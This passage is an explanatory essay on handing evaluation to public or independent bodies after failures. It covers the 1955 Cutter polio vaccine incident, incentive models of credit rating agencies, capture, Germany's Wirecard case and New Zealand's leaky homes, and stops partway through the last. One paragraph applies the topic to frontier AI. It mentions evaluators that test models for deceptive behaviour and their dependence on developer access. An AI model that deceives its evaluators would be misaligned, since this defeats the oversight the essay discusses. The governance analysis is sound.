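# Replacing private evaluators with public or independent ones after serious failures

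## Who checks safety claims, and what it means to replace the checker

An evaluator is a person or body that examines a product, firm or claim and reports to people who cannot check it themselves. Auditors do this for company accounts, rating agencies for bonds, and drug regulators for medicines. When an evaluator fails badly, the people who relied on it may turn to another, often a government agency or an outside body with no stake in the product. This replacement changes who does the checking, or whom people trust to vouch for the result. The polio vaccine of 1955 is a useful first case because several kinds of evaluator were involved and the government published a detailed account within weeks.

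### The Cutter incident

Jonas Salk's polio vaccine contained poliovirus treated with formaldehyde, which left it harmless but still able to provoke antibodies. A charity, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, ran the 1954 field trial with more than 1.8 million children. The Foundation required three laboratories to test every batch: the manufacturer's, Salk's, and the federal government's Laboratory of Biologics Control. A firm also had to produce 11 batches in a row without live virus, according to *From the Laboratory of Hygiene to CBER*, a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) history of vaccine regulation. In March 1954 two of the first six batches failed in the federal laboratory and two more failed the manufacturers' own tests, so the Foundation's advisers postponed the trial for four weeks.

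On 12 April 1955 Thomas Francis of the University of Michigan, whom the Foundation had hired to analyse the trial, announced that the vaccine was safe and 80 to 90 percent effective. The government licensed six manufacturers the same day, and the trial's safeguards no longer applied. The law required a firm to submit only its protocols, the written records of how it made and tested its vaccine, to get a licence. The Laboratory of Biologics Control released most lots after reading those records. According to the Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955), the Laboratory completed its own tissue-culture tests for live virus on about half of the lots before release, and monkey tests on six.

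A report of polio in a vaccinated child came from Chicago on 25 April, and five more came from California the next day. All six children had received vaccine from Cutter Laboratories. On 27 April the Surgeon General asked Cutter to recall its vaccine, and the firm did so at once. On 7 May he recommended that doctors suspend all polio vaccination.

Counts of the harm vary with their date and definition. Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall, in *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955*, accepted 204 cases up to late October of that year, 158 of them paralytic, with 11 deaths. Only 79 of the 204 patients had received the vaccine; 105 were family members of vaccinated people and 20 were community contacts. The FDA history gives a later total of 260 cases, 192 of them paralytic. A recent review, *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, gives 164 cases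 of severe paralysis and 10 deaths. The FDA history also traces the live virus to two batches. That may be too simple, because Langmuir and colleagues linked cases to most of Cutter's lots. The two lots used in Idaho did have a much higher rate, with 152 cases per 100,000 inoculations, compared with 11 to 15 for the other school-clinic lots with any cases.

The protocols misled the federal scientists because they covered only the lots that a firm wanted to sell. Cutter had thrown away a number of batches that contained live virus, and no rule required it to tell anyone. Suppose that a firm makes 20 lots, that 10 contain live virus, and that its test catches 8 of those 10. The firm discards the 8 and submits 12 clean records, 2 of which are wrong. Someone who reads only those records has no cause for alarm, but anyone who also knows about the discards can see that the process fails at least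 two times in five and that only an imperfect test keeps the failures off the market. These numbers are invented, but the Public Health Service found the same pattern in May 1955, when manufacturers finally disclosed their full production data. Live virus had turned up fairly often after the point at which the formaldehyde should have destroyed it.

Lax checking was only part of the problem. *The Cutter Incident* (Treanor, 2006), a review of Paul Offit's book of the same name, lists several causes, including an inactivation procedure that the manufacturers did not completely understand. A better test would have helped more than having more people run the same weak one.

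In June 1955 the Public Health Service turned the Laboratory of Biologics Control, until then one unit of a research institute, into a separate Division of Biologics Standards with more staff and facilities. Manufacturers now had to sample their vaccine more uniformly and test it at more points, including after bottling. The Division still relied on the manufacturers' tests but observed much more closely how they ran them, and by July it had assigned six scientists to the six firms' plants. It did not plan to repeat all the tests. The Public Health Service argued that simply repeating them added little safety, and that federal scientists would do more good by watching production and finding out how sensitive the tests were.

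The government cleared Parke Davis's vaccine again on 13 May and Eli Lilly's two days later, but large-scale vaccination resumed only in the autumn, partly because supply was limited. Between the revision of the tests in late May and 8 July, about 1.8 million one-cubic-centimetre doses became available, whereas the government had released some 10.5 million between 12 and 27 April.

Demand is harder to judge. In April 1955, 84 percent of Americans told Gallup that they planned to have their child vaccinated, according to the Marist Poll. Gallup surveyed the public again in January 1957 for the Foundation, which was concerned about how many people had not taken the vaccine. *More complicated than I thought, part 3* (2021), on the blog Just the Social Facts, reports that this survey found strong approval of the vaccine at all levels of education. But people can approve of a vaccine and still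 put off getting it, and the two polls do not show whether the memory of Cutter deterred anyone.

### Kinds of evaluator

Cutter's testing of its own lots was first-party evaluation, in which the maker of a product checks it. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, notes that this has advantages for AI, since the firm has the best access to the relevant material and internal checks can improve how it manages risk. The agency still thought self-assessment unlikely to be enough, partly because firms may forgive themselves more readily than outsiders would. It also noted that a firm under pressure to publish its internal findings may look less hard for problems. Cutter's tests did catch contaminated batches, but the news stayed inside the firm.

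A third-party evaluator is separate from both the maker and the state, and may be a company or a non-profit. Some writers use the term more narrowly. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study of the emerging trade of AI auditing, calls an outside evaluator "second-party" if it has a contract with the company it examines and "third-party" only if it has none, though the paper notes that the line is often unclear in practice. The wider definition does not specify who pays the evaluator, so a separate term, "client-pays", describes an arrangement in which the party being checked chooses and pays its evaluator.

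Francis's position in the polio trial was close to client-pays. The Foundation that hired him had funded Salk's research, and in the same month it ordered up to 27 million cubic centimetres of vaccine to keep the manufacturers in production, so it can hardly have been neutral about the result. His finding still held up. In preliminary data from upstate New York for the 1955 season, published by Langmuir and colleagues, paralytic polio struck 4.0 per 100,000 vaccinated children and 20.9 per 100,000 unvaccinated children, a rate about 81 percent lower among the vaccinated. The figure is rough because the children were not randomly assigned to groups, but it falls within the range Francis announced. Payment from an interested party is a reason to suspect an evaluation, but it does not prove the evaluation wrong.

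The Laboratory of Biologics Control acted as a public evaluator, a government body that does the checking itself, when it ran its own tissue-culture or monkey tests. When it released a lot on the manufacturer's records alone, the arrangement was close to delegation, in which a public authority lets a private party perform checks in its name. Parents saw a federally licensed vaccine, but for about half of the lots, the only completed tests for live virus were the manufacturer's. Under public supervision, a government body licenses, inspects or punishes private evaluators, who still do the checking. The new Division did something similar with the manufacturers' own testers when it sent scientists into the plants.

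### Authority and trust

The body with formal authority to check a product may not be the one whose results the public trusts. In 1902, after diphtheria antitoxin contaminated with tetanus killed 13 children in St. Louis, Congress gave the federal government authority over vaccines, including the power to license and inspect manufacturers and sample their products. The city's own health department had made the antitoxin, so public bodies can also fail when they check their own products. The Public Health Service held the federal authority before and after the Cutter incident, under the same basic law, but changed how it used that authority.

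In May 1955, the public counting of polio cases probably reassured people more than any change in legal powers did. On 28 April the Surgeon General had created a Poliomyelitis Surveillance Unit to collect and verify reports of cases. The unit did not license manufacturers or release vaccine. But the public was anxious for news, and the New York Times printed the investigators' daily reports on its front page for a month, according to *Disease Detectives Called in to Solve Polio Scare*. That article credits the investigators with calming the public and rescuing the vaccine. This may be too generous, since President Eisenhower also issued a statement of confidence in the vaccine, which the archive site DocsTeach reproduces in *Press Release Statement by the President About the Polio Vaccine Situation*.

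A public authority can also lose its role when people stop trusting it. In 1813 Congress passed a law creating a federal agent to supply genuine smallpox vaccine. Congress repealed the law in 1822, after people believed the agent's vaccine had caused a smallpox outbreak in North Carolina, and control returned to local authorities.

### Five outcomes after a failure

Once an evaluator has failed, the checking can go in one of five directions.

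- A public body takes over, and a government agency performs the tests or inspections that private evaluators performed before.
- Private evaluators keep the work under public supervision, with a government body that can license, inspect or punish them.
- An independent body steps in from outside both the industry and the state, such as a charity or a university. The Foundation and Francis played this part in the 1954 trial, although no earlier scandal had put them there.
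- The industry polices itself more strictly. In May 1955, with the federal requirements still under revision, two polio vaccine manufacturers that were getting inconsistent results held back a large amount of vaccine.
- Nothing changes, in the sense that the same evaluator keeps the job on much the same terms. In 1942 a yellow fever vaccine that contained human blood serum gave 28,000 American military personnel jaundice, and a hundred people died. The federal division responsible for the safety of blood products investigated the cause and remained in charge.

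Actual cases tend to be mixtures. The response to Cutter fell between a public takeover and public supervision, because federal scientists did more of their own work while the manufacturers went on testing. A transfer also doesn't have to be final. *Organizational Changes* recounts that the government moved the Division of Biologics Standards into the FDA in 1972 because the division had not set up a review of whether its products worked.

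### Three measures of success

A new evaluator can be as bad as the old one, so a transfer alone is little evidence that the reform worked. One measure of success is accuracy, meaning whether the checks now catch more of the bad items without rejecting more of the good ones. The 1955 reforms probably improved accuracy, since the new tests were more sensitive and federal scientists could see what happened inside the plants. But testing still had limits. Several polio cases in Maryland raised strong suspicion of one lot of vaccine from another manufacturer, Wyeth, yet the new Division and independent laboratories tested that lot extensively and never found live virus.

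Another measure is whether the products being checked become safer. Langmuir and colleagues reported in November 1955 that no lot released under the revised standards had come under suspicion. Their unit belonged to the Public Health Service, so the agency was evaluating its own reform, but states supplied the case reports and more than 40 government and university laboratories supplied the virus findings. New rules do not guarantee greater safety. After the jaundice outbreak, federal regulations of 1949 required manufacturers to irradiate blood plasma with ultraviolet light, but within a few years government scientists found that transfusions were still transmitting hepatitis.

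Any assessment of safety also has to count the harm caused by delays from checking. While the stricter tests held up supply, children went without a vaccine that worked. If the upstate New York figures are roughly right, this led to about 17 more paralytic cases per 100,000 unvaccinated children in a single season.

The remaining measure is whether people rely on the results as much as the results warrant. In April 1955 parents trusted the vaccine more than the checks on it justified. By January 1957 the checks were better, but the Foundation was worrying about people who weren't getting vaccinated. A reform fails on this measure if it restores confidence in a poor evaluator or builds a good one that people ignore.

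Frontier AI already has evaluators of each kind. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, test their own systems, and NTIA judged in 2024 that these internal evaluations were more mature than independent ones. Private third-party evaluators include METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete on their own, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Public evaluators include the UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's technology department, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, also enforces the European Union's rules for general-purpose models. METR and Apollo Research generally need a developer's consent to examine a model before its release, so they face a version of the problem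 the federal laboratory had with Cutter's discarded batches.

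## Theories of why paid evaluators fail and when trust moves

The standard defence of paid evaluators is that their business depends on their reputation. If people stop believing an auditor or a rating agency, clients have no reason to keep paying it, so on this argument a false report is bad for business even if the evaluator has no scruples. Jeon and Lovo (2013), in *Credit Rating Industry*, describe this as the traditional view of credit rating agencies. They note that it holds only if the evaluator's reputation is worth more to it than the gain from a false certificate.

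### What honesty costs

Suppose that an evaluator has n clients, each worth 10 in future fees, and that one client's product deserves to fail. If the evaluator says so, that client leaves for good, at a cost of 10. If the evaluator passes the product, it keeps the client, but with probability p someone discovers the false pass, and then all n clients leave, at a cost of 10n. The expected cost of lying is 10pn, so honesty pays only if 10pn is at least 10, which means

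p ≥ 1/n.

For an evaluator with 20 clients, honesty is profitable if the chance of discovery is at least 5 percent. With five clients, the chance must be at least 20 percent. Raising fees for all clients doesn't change these thresholds, because the fee cancels out. An evaluator of frontier AI models has only a handful of possible clients, so the chance of discovery must be high for honesty to be profitable. An evaluator that charges nothing can face the same choice, because a developer can withdraw access to its models instead of a fee.

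The formula assumes that an honest fail always loses the client, that all clients are the same size, and that discovery destroys the whole business. Changing these assumptions moves the threshold a long way.

| Situation | Honesty pays if | With 20 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Clients are equal, and all leave after a scandal | p ≥ 1/n | 5% |
| The failing client supplies half of all fees | p ≥ 1/2 | 50% |
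| Only a tenth of the business leaves after a scandal | p ≥ 10/n | 50% |
| Eight clients deserve to fail, and one event would expose every false pass | p ≥ 8/n | 40% |
| An honest fail loses the client only one time in five | p ≥ 1/(5n) | 1% |

The dominant-client case is realistic. Shapiro observed in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* (1987) that a negative report usually ends the business relationship, and that a single client may supply half or more of an accounting firm's revenue. The same client may also buy consulting or tax advice, so the firm would lose more by offending it. Delay also raises the basic threshold. For 20 clients, it rises from 5 to about 8 percent if a scandal is five years away and the evaluator discounts the future at 10 percent a year.

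The case of eight bad clients is the most worrying because a whole line of business goes wrong at once. Once an evaluator has passed several bad products that would all fail in the same downturn, passing another bad one adds almost nothing to the evaluator's risk.

This reasoning assumes that evaluators act only on calculated self-interest. Real evaluators also have consciences and professional pride, and they face lawsuits and fines. Shapiro thought most of them undoubtedly resist the temptation. The calculation shows only that the market gives little protection when they don't.

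### Models of the rating agencies

Economists have worked out these incentives most fully for credit rating agencies, which grade the chance that a borrower will fail to repay. John Moody founded the first bond-rating agency in 1909, and for six decades the agencies sold their ratings to investors. In the early 1970s they began charging issuers, the companies and institutions that sell the bonds, partly because photocopiers let investors read the ratings without subscribing. Jeon and Lovo write that an issuer paid one fee to learn its likely rating and another to have the agency publish it.

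This arrangement seemed to work for about 30 years. The failures came with structured products, which pool many loans and divide the income so that some investors bear losses before others. Roughly 60 percent of these products worldwide were rated AAA, the top rating, compared with less than 1 percent of corporate bonds. Many of the AAA products had their ratings cut sharply in the crash of 2007 and 2008.

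Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, asked whether reputation could have prevented this. In their model, an agency may be committed to the truth or may be an opportunist that does whatever earns the most, and investors can judge which only by its record. An opportunist has a reason to rate honestly for a time, because issuers will pay more for a high rating from an agency with a better reputation. But that reputation also makes inflated ratings more profitable. The opportunist stays honest only if enough of its income comes from work other than rating complex products. If those products supply most of its income, it is sometimes lax, and it is certain to inflate its ratings once its reputation is good enough. It then loses investors' trust and, if it survives, has to rebuild it before the cycle repeats.

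A spotless record is therefore weaker evidence of future honesty than it looks. In support, Mathis and colleagues showed that, other things being equal, the share of subprime mortgage securities rated AAA rose over the eight years before they wrote. That fits their model, but it would also fit an honest mistake, because the agencies' assumptions were extremely optimistic. Fitch's rating model in 2007 assumed that house prices would keep rising, and it failed if they fell by even 2 percent.

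Ratings can be too high even if every agency is honest. In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2008), Skreta and Veldkamp assumed that each agency makes an unbiased estimate, but the issuer sees several and publishes only the highest. Suppose a bond is worth 100, and each agency is equally likely to say 90 or 110. An issuer that consults two agencies can publish 110 three times out of four, so the published figure averages 105. With three agencies it averages 107.5. If the bond is simple and the agencies say 99 or 101, consulting two adds only half a point.

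Issuers gain from shopping for the best rating only when agencies disagree, which explains why a payment system from the 1970s could do its damage thirty years later, when securities had become more complex. Adding agencies makes the bias worse because issuers have more ratings to choose from. Skreta and Veldkamp considered having investors commission the ratings instead, which reduces the bias but may leave too few investors willing to pay. Shopping probably explains only part of the crash. Jeon and Lovo cite Benmelech and Dlugosz's finding that agencies were more likely to downgrade securities with a single rating, as the theory predicts, but more than 80 percent of the securities in that study had two or three ratings.

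Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, combined ratings shopping with agencies that understate risk to win business and investors who take ratings at face value. The investors' trust matters because sceptical buyers would discount a rating that the issuer had picked. In an earlier version of the paper, Bolton and colleagues found that two competing agencies can serve investors worse than a monopolist, because an issuer rejected by one can go to the other. They also found that agencies are more likely to understate risk in booms. This is consistent with the 1/n example, since few bad bonds default in good times and p is therefore low.

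The evidence on competition between evaluators is mixed. According to Jeon and Lovo, Becker and Milbourn found that Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher and less informative ratings as Fitch became a serious rival. Doherty and colleagues found the opposite in insurance, where Standard & Poor's applied stricter standards than A. M. Best when it entered a market that Best had held alone. Competition seems to do harm mainly where customers want a high rating more than an accurate one.

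Regulation can create customers who need a rating whether or not it is accurate. From 1930, US regulators wrote ratings into their rules for banks and other investors, and from 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, recognised only a few agencies for this purpose. A fund that may hold only highly rated bonds will pay for a rating it thinks is worthless, because it cannot buy the bond without one. When the SEC added Dominion Bond Rating Service to its list in 2003, the yields on bonds that the firm rated changed, especially near the grade at which the rules take effect. Cole and Cooley, in *Rating Agencies*, go further and argue that reputation would keep ratings sound if regulators did not rely on them so heavily.

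Their argument is hard to reconcile with Mathis and colleagues' result, but both sides agree that reputation disciplines an evaluator only if people who stop trusting it are free to leave, and delegation takes away some of that freedom.

Several proposed remedies would still use private evaluators. Bolton and colleagues suggested that issuers pay before they learn the rating, and that the law require every rating to be published. Jeon and Lovo discuss compulsory rotation of agencies and a central board that assigns them to issuers. In the 1/n example, assignment makes an evaluator less likely to lose future work for honestly failing a client, which lowers the threshold.

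### When belief shifts to someone else

These models explain why a paid evaluator might fail, but not where people turn afterwards. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, gives a simple account. Suppose that people are 90 percent confident that the private evaluators in some trade are sound. In any year, a serious failure has a probability of 0.01 if they are sound and 0.20 if they are not. After one failure, the probability that they are sound is

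(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20) = 0.009 / 0.029 ≈ 0.31.

One bad year has cut confidence in the private evaluators from 90 to 31 percent. If people think a public body is 60 percent likely to be sound, they would have ignored it before the failure but will prefer it now. If they put that likelihood at only 25 percent, they will stay with the private evaluators, even though they no longer trust them much. So where people have a low opinion of their government, even a very bad private failure can leave trust where it was. Some people may also stop relying on anyone, like the few in Shapiro's essay who keep their money in mattresses.

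Initial confidence matters as much as the failure. If confidence starts at 99 percent, the same failure lowers it only to 83 percent, and people would stay with the private evaluators even if they could switch to a public body in which they had 60 percent confidence. A second failure the following year would lower confidence in the private evaluators to about 20 percent.

Trust can also recover. Each year without a failure is mild evidence of soundness. In the original example, six such years would raise trust in the private evaluators from 31 percent to just above 60, and about 14 would return it to 90. But they can build this new record only if they are still doing the checking. If a public body has taken over their work, they can't, so the transfer can last long after the reason for it has gone.

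The cause of a failure determines how far the damage spreads. Suppose one partner at one firm took bribes. That could happen almost as easily in a sound trade as in an unsound one, with a probability of, say, 0.01 in a sound trade and 0.02 in an unsound one. Confidence that the trade is sound then falls only from 90 to 82 percent, and the guilty firm's clients will move to its competitors. If the failure came from something every firm shares, such as who pays them, switching firms won't help, and the larger fall to 31 percent is justified.

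Trust also has no reason to move if the public body shares the cause of the failure. If private evaluators failed because nobody knew how to do a test properly, a government laboratory using the same test would have failed too. Applying the same evidence to the public body then cuts its 60 percent to about 7 percent. The case for a transfer is therefore strongest when the fault is widespread among private evaluators and confined to them. Payment by the client fits this description much better than weak science does.

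In the Cutter incident, testing was weak across the manufacturers, and the federal laboratory had relied on their records. This may help explain why the government reformed the manufacturers' testing instead of taking it over.

Jeon and Lovo describe an extra obstacle for a new independent evaluator. If a newcomer honestly gives a bond a low rating, the bond is not issued, so nobody finds out whether the rating was right and the newcomer cannot build a record by being strict. A newcomer that must prove itself within a limited time loses its credibility altogether. In their model, it can enter the market only after the established agency's reputation falls below its own. A government body can avoid this obstacle because it can be assigned work by law before it has any record.

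People may also keep relying on evaluators they no longer trust. The large rating agencies lost much of their reputation in 2008 but remained powerful, partly because rules and private contracts still called for their ratings. Shapiro asked why the public often ignores failures that expose a weakness in the whole system, while isolated failures cause near-panic. Bayes' rule describes how people should revise their beliefs if they know what a failure means, but in the first weeks after a failure they rarely know.

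### Why strangers need institutions

Sociologists take a longer view, in which new guardians can appear without any scandal. In *Production of Trust* (1986), Lynne Zucker studied the United States between 1840 and 1920 and distinguished three kinds of trust, based on past dealings, shared background and institutions. *Interorganizational trust production contingent on product and performance uncertainty* (Schilke, Wiedenfels and colleagues, 2017), which Zucker co-wrote, applies the same categories to relations between firms. According to Shapiro's summary of the 1986 study, immigration, internal migration, long-distance trade and rapid business turnover weakened the trust that Americans had built through personal dealings. People were increasingly buying from strangers they might never meet again.

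On this account, demand for certificates, licences and inspections grows with the distance between buyer and seller. Zucker and Darby found a similar pattern among scientists in *Social Construction of Trust to Protect Ideas and Data in Space Science*, which used interviews about collaborations in space science and geophysics. People built more new institutions when they needed trust more, and fewer when they already had plenty of it. A failure may therefore speed up a change that was already coming. In a single case, it is hard to separate the effect of the failure from the effect of growing distance, because a trade that is growing fast among strangers will also produce more scandals.

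In Shapiro's account, people hire an agent because they lack the time, access or expertise to do something themselves. For the same reasons, they can't check the agent, so they rely on a guardian, such as an auditor or an inspector. But the guardian also knows more than they do and works out of their sight, so they need someone to check the guardian too. Her answer to who guards the guardians is "Trust does", and she compares responding to each failure with another layer of trust to throwing good money after bad.

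Adding guardians can help if they look at different records from different angles, since one may catch what another missed. If each relies on the others' work, a single error can set off a chain of failures. Extra guardians also give fraudsters more certificates to collect, and Shapiro noted that some swindlers seek out inspection because a pass helps them sell. She admitted that her account was broad and showed "empirical irreverence", and that people go on trusting strangers anyway. Her argument implies that handing evaluation to the state doesn't end the problem, though a public evaluator could still be better than a private one.

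Economists Glaeser and Shleifer offer a more specific reason to prefer the state, arguing that powerful firms may find private lawsuits easier to subvert than regulation, especially as firms grow. *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (2003) tried to explain why the United States turned to regulation in the early twentieth century after leaving much of the control of business to private lawsuits. In their model, a society can let victims sue after an accident, regulate precautions beforehand, do both, or do neither, and a powerful firm can subvert lawsuits or regulation at a cost.

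The larger the penalty, the more a defendant gains by corrupting the court. Suppose, using invented numbers, that corrupting a court costs 1 million dollars. A workshop facing a claim for 100,000 dollars will pay it, but a railway facing a claim for 5 million will save money by corrupting the court. If an inspector instead fines the railway 50,000 dollars for a missing guard rail, it has much less reason to spend a million on corruption. Frequent small penalties for poor precautions can therefore be enforced where a rare large one would not be.

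The model concerns accidents and business in general, but it applies to evaluators too, because the fear of a lawsuit is one of the things that keep an auditor honest. If rich clients and their auditors can wear down the courts, auditors lose that fear, and checking in advance becomes more attractive. *Efficient Regulation* (Shleifer 2010) makes the wider claim that regulation is so common because courts fail to settle disputes cheaply, predictably and impartially. A reply, *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business*, objects that powerful parties can subvert regulators as well, so neither courts nor regulators are better in every case. Glaeser and Shleifer's model allows for this. The disagreement is about how often regulators are harder to subvert than courts, which depends on the country and industry.

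### The case against public evaluators

The best-known reason for doubt is capture. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example to keep out competitors. Suppose that a rule brings ten firms 1 million dollars each and costs ten million consumers 2 dollars each. The public loses twice what the firms gain, but each firm has enough at stake to hire a lobbyist, while 2 dollars is too little to give any consumer a reason to write a letter.

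Regulators can be captured without bribery. Officials may hope for jobs in the industry, or may come to see its problems as the industry does. Shapiro treated the movement of staff between regulators and firms as comparable to the corruption of private inspectors. A public evaluator avoids the 1/n problem, since a firm that dislikes its verdict usually can't switch to another evaluator. But the firm can still complain to a minister, and if there are only a few large firms, the ministry will know them all.

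Public evaluators may also lack expertise. Shapiro cites defenders of self-regulation who point out that a company's own inspectors are always on site, know its particular hazards, and hear things that people would not tell an outsider. Government scientists in 1955 gained some of this knowledge by going into the vaccine plants. A public body that only reads documents from outside may be independent but still know too little to find problems.

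Political direction is a separate danger, because the government may have its own stake in the verdict. Jeon and Lovo set out arguments for and against a public rating body for Europe. It could choose criteria that suit the public, such as how much of a bond's risk comes from the whole economy and how much from the borrower alone. It would also take away the private agencies' income from selling compliance. But they doubted whether building its credibility from nothing would be worthwhile. They wrote during the eurozone crisis, when Moody's lowered its rating of Greek government debt by nine notches in fifteen months. A body that answered to European governments would have had to grade that debt while those governments were lending to Greece.

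Legislators who fear such interference can limit the evaluator's discretion, but this creates other problems. Shapiro quotes a 1984 editorial on William Ruckelshaus's departure from the Environmental Protection Agency, in which Ruckelshaus complained that Congress wrote environmental law on the assumption that nobody would administer it fairly. The rules left the agency too little room to use its judgement.

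Finally, public evaluators may be slow because of how people assign blame. Suppose that passing a harmful product does nine times as much damage as holding back a good one. The agency should then pass anything with less than a 10 percent chance of being harmful. But victims of a harmful product can be identified and can sue, while people who went without a good one may never know it. If officials expect 99 times as much blame for a bad pass as for a needless delay, they will hold back everything with more than a 1 percent risk. Products with a risk between 1 and 10 percent will stay off the market, although the public would be better off with them. Shapiro saw the same effect in medicine, where greater liability leads to unnecessary tests and surgery.

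Evaluators paid by their clients tend to approve too much and public ones too little, but the second tendency is less consistent than it sounds. Federal officials licensed the polio vaccine at once when the country was waiting for it and they would have been held responsible for a delay. They became much more careful after the Cutter cases, when they had to answer for the vaccine.

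## Cases in which a public body took over the checking

By the reasoning above, moving checks from private evaluators to a public body makes most sense when the fault is widespread among private evaluators and confined to them. Since 2000, Germany has made this change for company accounts, New Zealand for houses and England for tower blocks, although public bodies had shared in the failure in all three countries.

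### Germany: company accounts after Wirecard

From 2005 a private association, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP, or DPR in German), examined the accounts of listed companies. This was in addition to the audit that each company bought from an accounting firm. Listed companies funded FREP through a levy and could not choose another examiner, so the arrangement was not client-pays. Cooperation was voluntary, but if a company refused or disputed FREP's findings, the case went to BaFin, Germany's federal financial regulator.

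*Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020), a report by ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, shows that companies refused to cooperate in 33 of FREP's 1,537 examinations over 15 years and rejected the findings in 68. BaFin also found errors in about 80 percent of the disputed cases, so FREP was usually right when it reported a problem, but its great failure was an examination in which it found no problem.

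Wirecard processed electronic payments and joined the DAX, Germany's main share index, in 2018. Where it had no licence, it relied on partner firms, the largest of which were in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines. Wirecard booked the customers' fees as its own revenue and claimed to hold large sums from this business in escrow accounts managed by trustees. On 22 June 2020 it announced that 1.9 billion euros were missing, and it filed for insolvency within days.

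FREP examined Wirecard's 2014 accounts during 2015 and 2016 and found no error, although whistle-blowers and the press made allegations while it was working. It then did not examine the accounts for 2015, 2016 or 2017. BaFin asked for an examination of the accounts for the first half of 2018. The press published serious allegations about the partner business in early 2019, but neither body extended the examination to that business until October.

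BaFin could have taken over the Wirecard case from FREP if it had substantial doubts about FREP's work. It needed details of the examination to form those doubts, but it did not request them precisely enough, and FREP did not volunteer them. BaFin's accounts team also missed relevant press articles, including some that caused Wirecard's share price to fall sharply, and colleagues who knew of a worrying complaint did not pass it on. Some members of BaFin's market-abuse team traded in Wirecard securities. BaFin notified prosecutors on 18 June 2020, after the auditor EY told it that someone had falsified the confirmations of the escrow balances.

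ESMA graded both bodies:

| What ESMA assessed | FREP | BaFin |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and resources | Fully met expectations | Fully met |
| Independence | Fully met | Partially met |
| Choosing accounts to examine, 2015–2018 | Partially met | Largely met |
| Choosing accounts to examine, 2019–2020 | Fully met | Fully met |
| Conduct of examinations, 2015–2018 | Partially met | Not applicable |
| Conduct of examinations, 2019–2020 | Largely met | Largely met |

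ESMA assessed each body against its own duties, and BaFin's were lighter, so the columns are not directly comparable. Still, the private body was rated higher on independence. ESMA objected to the share trading and to how often and in how much detail BaFin reported to the finance ministry, sometimes before taking action. It found no concrete evidence that the ministry had interfered.

In a 2021 comment for SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, the economist Jan Krahnen called FREP a striking case of "industry capture" and welcomed its closure. ESMA, however, had seen evidence that FREP was independent of both Wirecard and EY. Both judgements may be right if the capture lay in a shared outlook. FREP recruited many of its examiners from audit firms and listed companies, on four-year contracts, with no waiting period before they went back. It was proud that companies could discuss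 their accounts with it as equals, an attitude that probably helped with honest mistakes but not with a fraud like Wirecard's.

ESMA's review was also limited, because it left out short selling and market abuse, where BaFin had made its most criticised decisions. In February 2019 BaFin banned new bets on a fall in Wirecard's share price for two months, and it later filed a criminal complaint against two *Financial Times* journalists who had reported on the company. Giegold (2020), in *ESMA report on Wirecard reveals deficits at BaFin*, called the framework of such reviews narrow. ESMA did fault both bodies it reviewed for failing to act on press reports when they chose which accounts to examine, so BETTER FINANCE (2020), an investors' group, overstated the case when it complained that the review had ignored how BaFin handled the warnings in the press.

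In 2021 Germany changed BaFin's leadership and enlarged its role. The finance ministry announced in January that BaFin's president, Felix Hufeld, would leave, and Mark Branson of the Swiss financial regulator replaced him in August. Parliament passed the Act to Strengthen Financial Market Integrity (FISG) on 20 May. According to PwC Deutschland's *Bundestag beschließt Finanzmarktintegritätsstärkungsgesetz* (2021), the finance committee had amended the government's draft only a day earlier to concentrate the checking of accounts in BaFin.

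BaFin has been the sole examiner since 1 January 2022. BaFin's *State-of-the-art supervision* (2022) lists its new powers to search premises and seize documents, question managers and auditors, examine accounts with forensic methods, and announce that an examination is under way. It no longer has to wait for another body to finish. BaFin also set up a task force that can begin an investigation at short notice with its own staff.

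These powers deal directly with several of the obstacles ESMA described. It is harder to establish whether BaFin now catches more false accounts, because a rise in the number of errors found could mean better checking or worse accounts, and a large fraud may stay hidden for years under either system. BaFin also used FREP's procedure for random sampling at first, so routine examinations changed less than the move to a new body might suggest.

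### New Zealand: private certifiers and leaky homes

Councils in New Zealand had a monopoly on building inspection until the Building Act 1991, which came fully into force in 1993. The Act let an owner hire a private certifier to check plans, inspect the work and certify that it met the building code. The Building Industry Authority, a public body, approved the certifiers and reviewed their work. The owner was often a developer who intended to sell, so any mistakes would affect a buyer who had not chosen the certifier.

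The Act also replaced the old rules on how to build with a code that set standards for how a building should perform and left the method open. An inspector now had to be "satisfied on reasonable grounds" that an unfamiliar design would work, and no rule required any particular inspection.

From the mid-1990s builders put up many houses in a Mediterranean style, with plaster-like cladding, no eaves and often no drainage gap behind the cladding. Rain got in and was trapped. From 1995 many builders also used untreated timber for the frames, which rotted quickly. Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* cites the most thorough estimate of the damage, by PricewaterhouseCoopers for the government in 2009. It estimated that 22,000 to 89,000 homes built between 1992 and 2008 were affected. For a consensus figure of 42,000 homes, repairs and associated costs came to NZ$11.3 billion in 2008 prices,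 or about NZ$269,000 a home.

That sum includes homes that councils inspected and leaves out whatever the 1991 reform saved, though it is often treated as the reform's cost. Layton pointed out that it falls to 5.6 billion in 1991 prices, and thought it conceivable that the reform brought a net benefit.

The first official inquiry, *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings* (Hunn, Bond and Kernohan, 2002), reported little difference between the performance of private certifiers and councils. Both accepted plans with too little detail and inspected too rarely. They also relied, often without further scrutiny, on product appraisals and on "producer statements", in which designers, engineers or contractors typically state that work meets certain specifications. Several people told the inquiry that the going rate for inspection fees would not pay for more visits. Some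 councils judged their staff by how many consents they issued and how fast, and local politicians wanted to attract developers.

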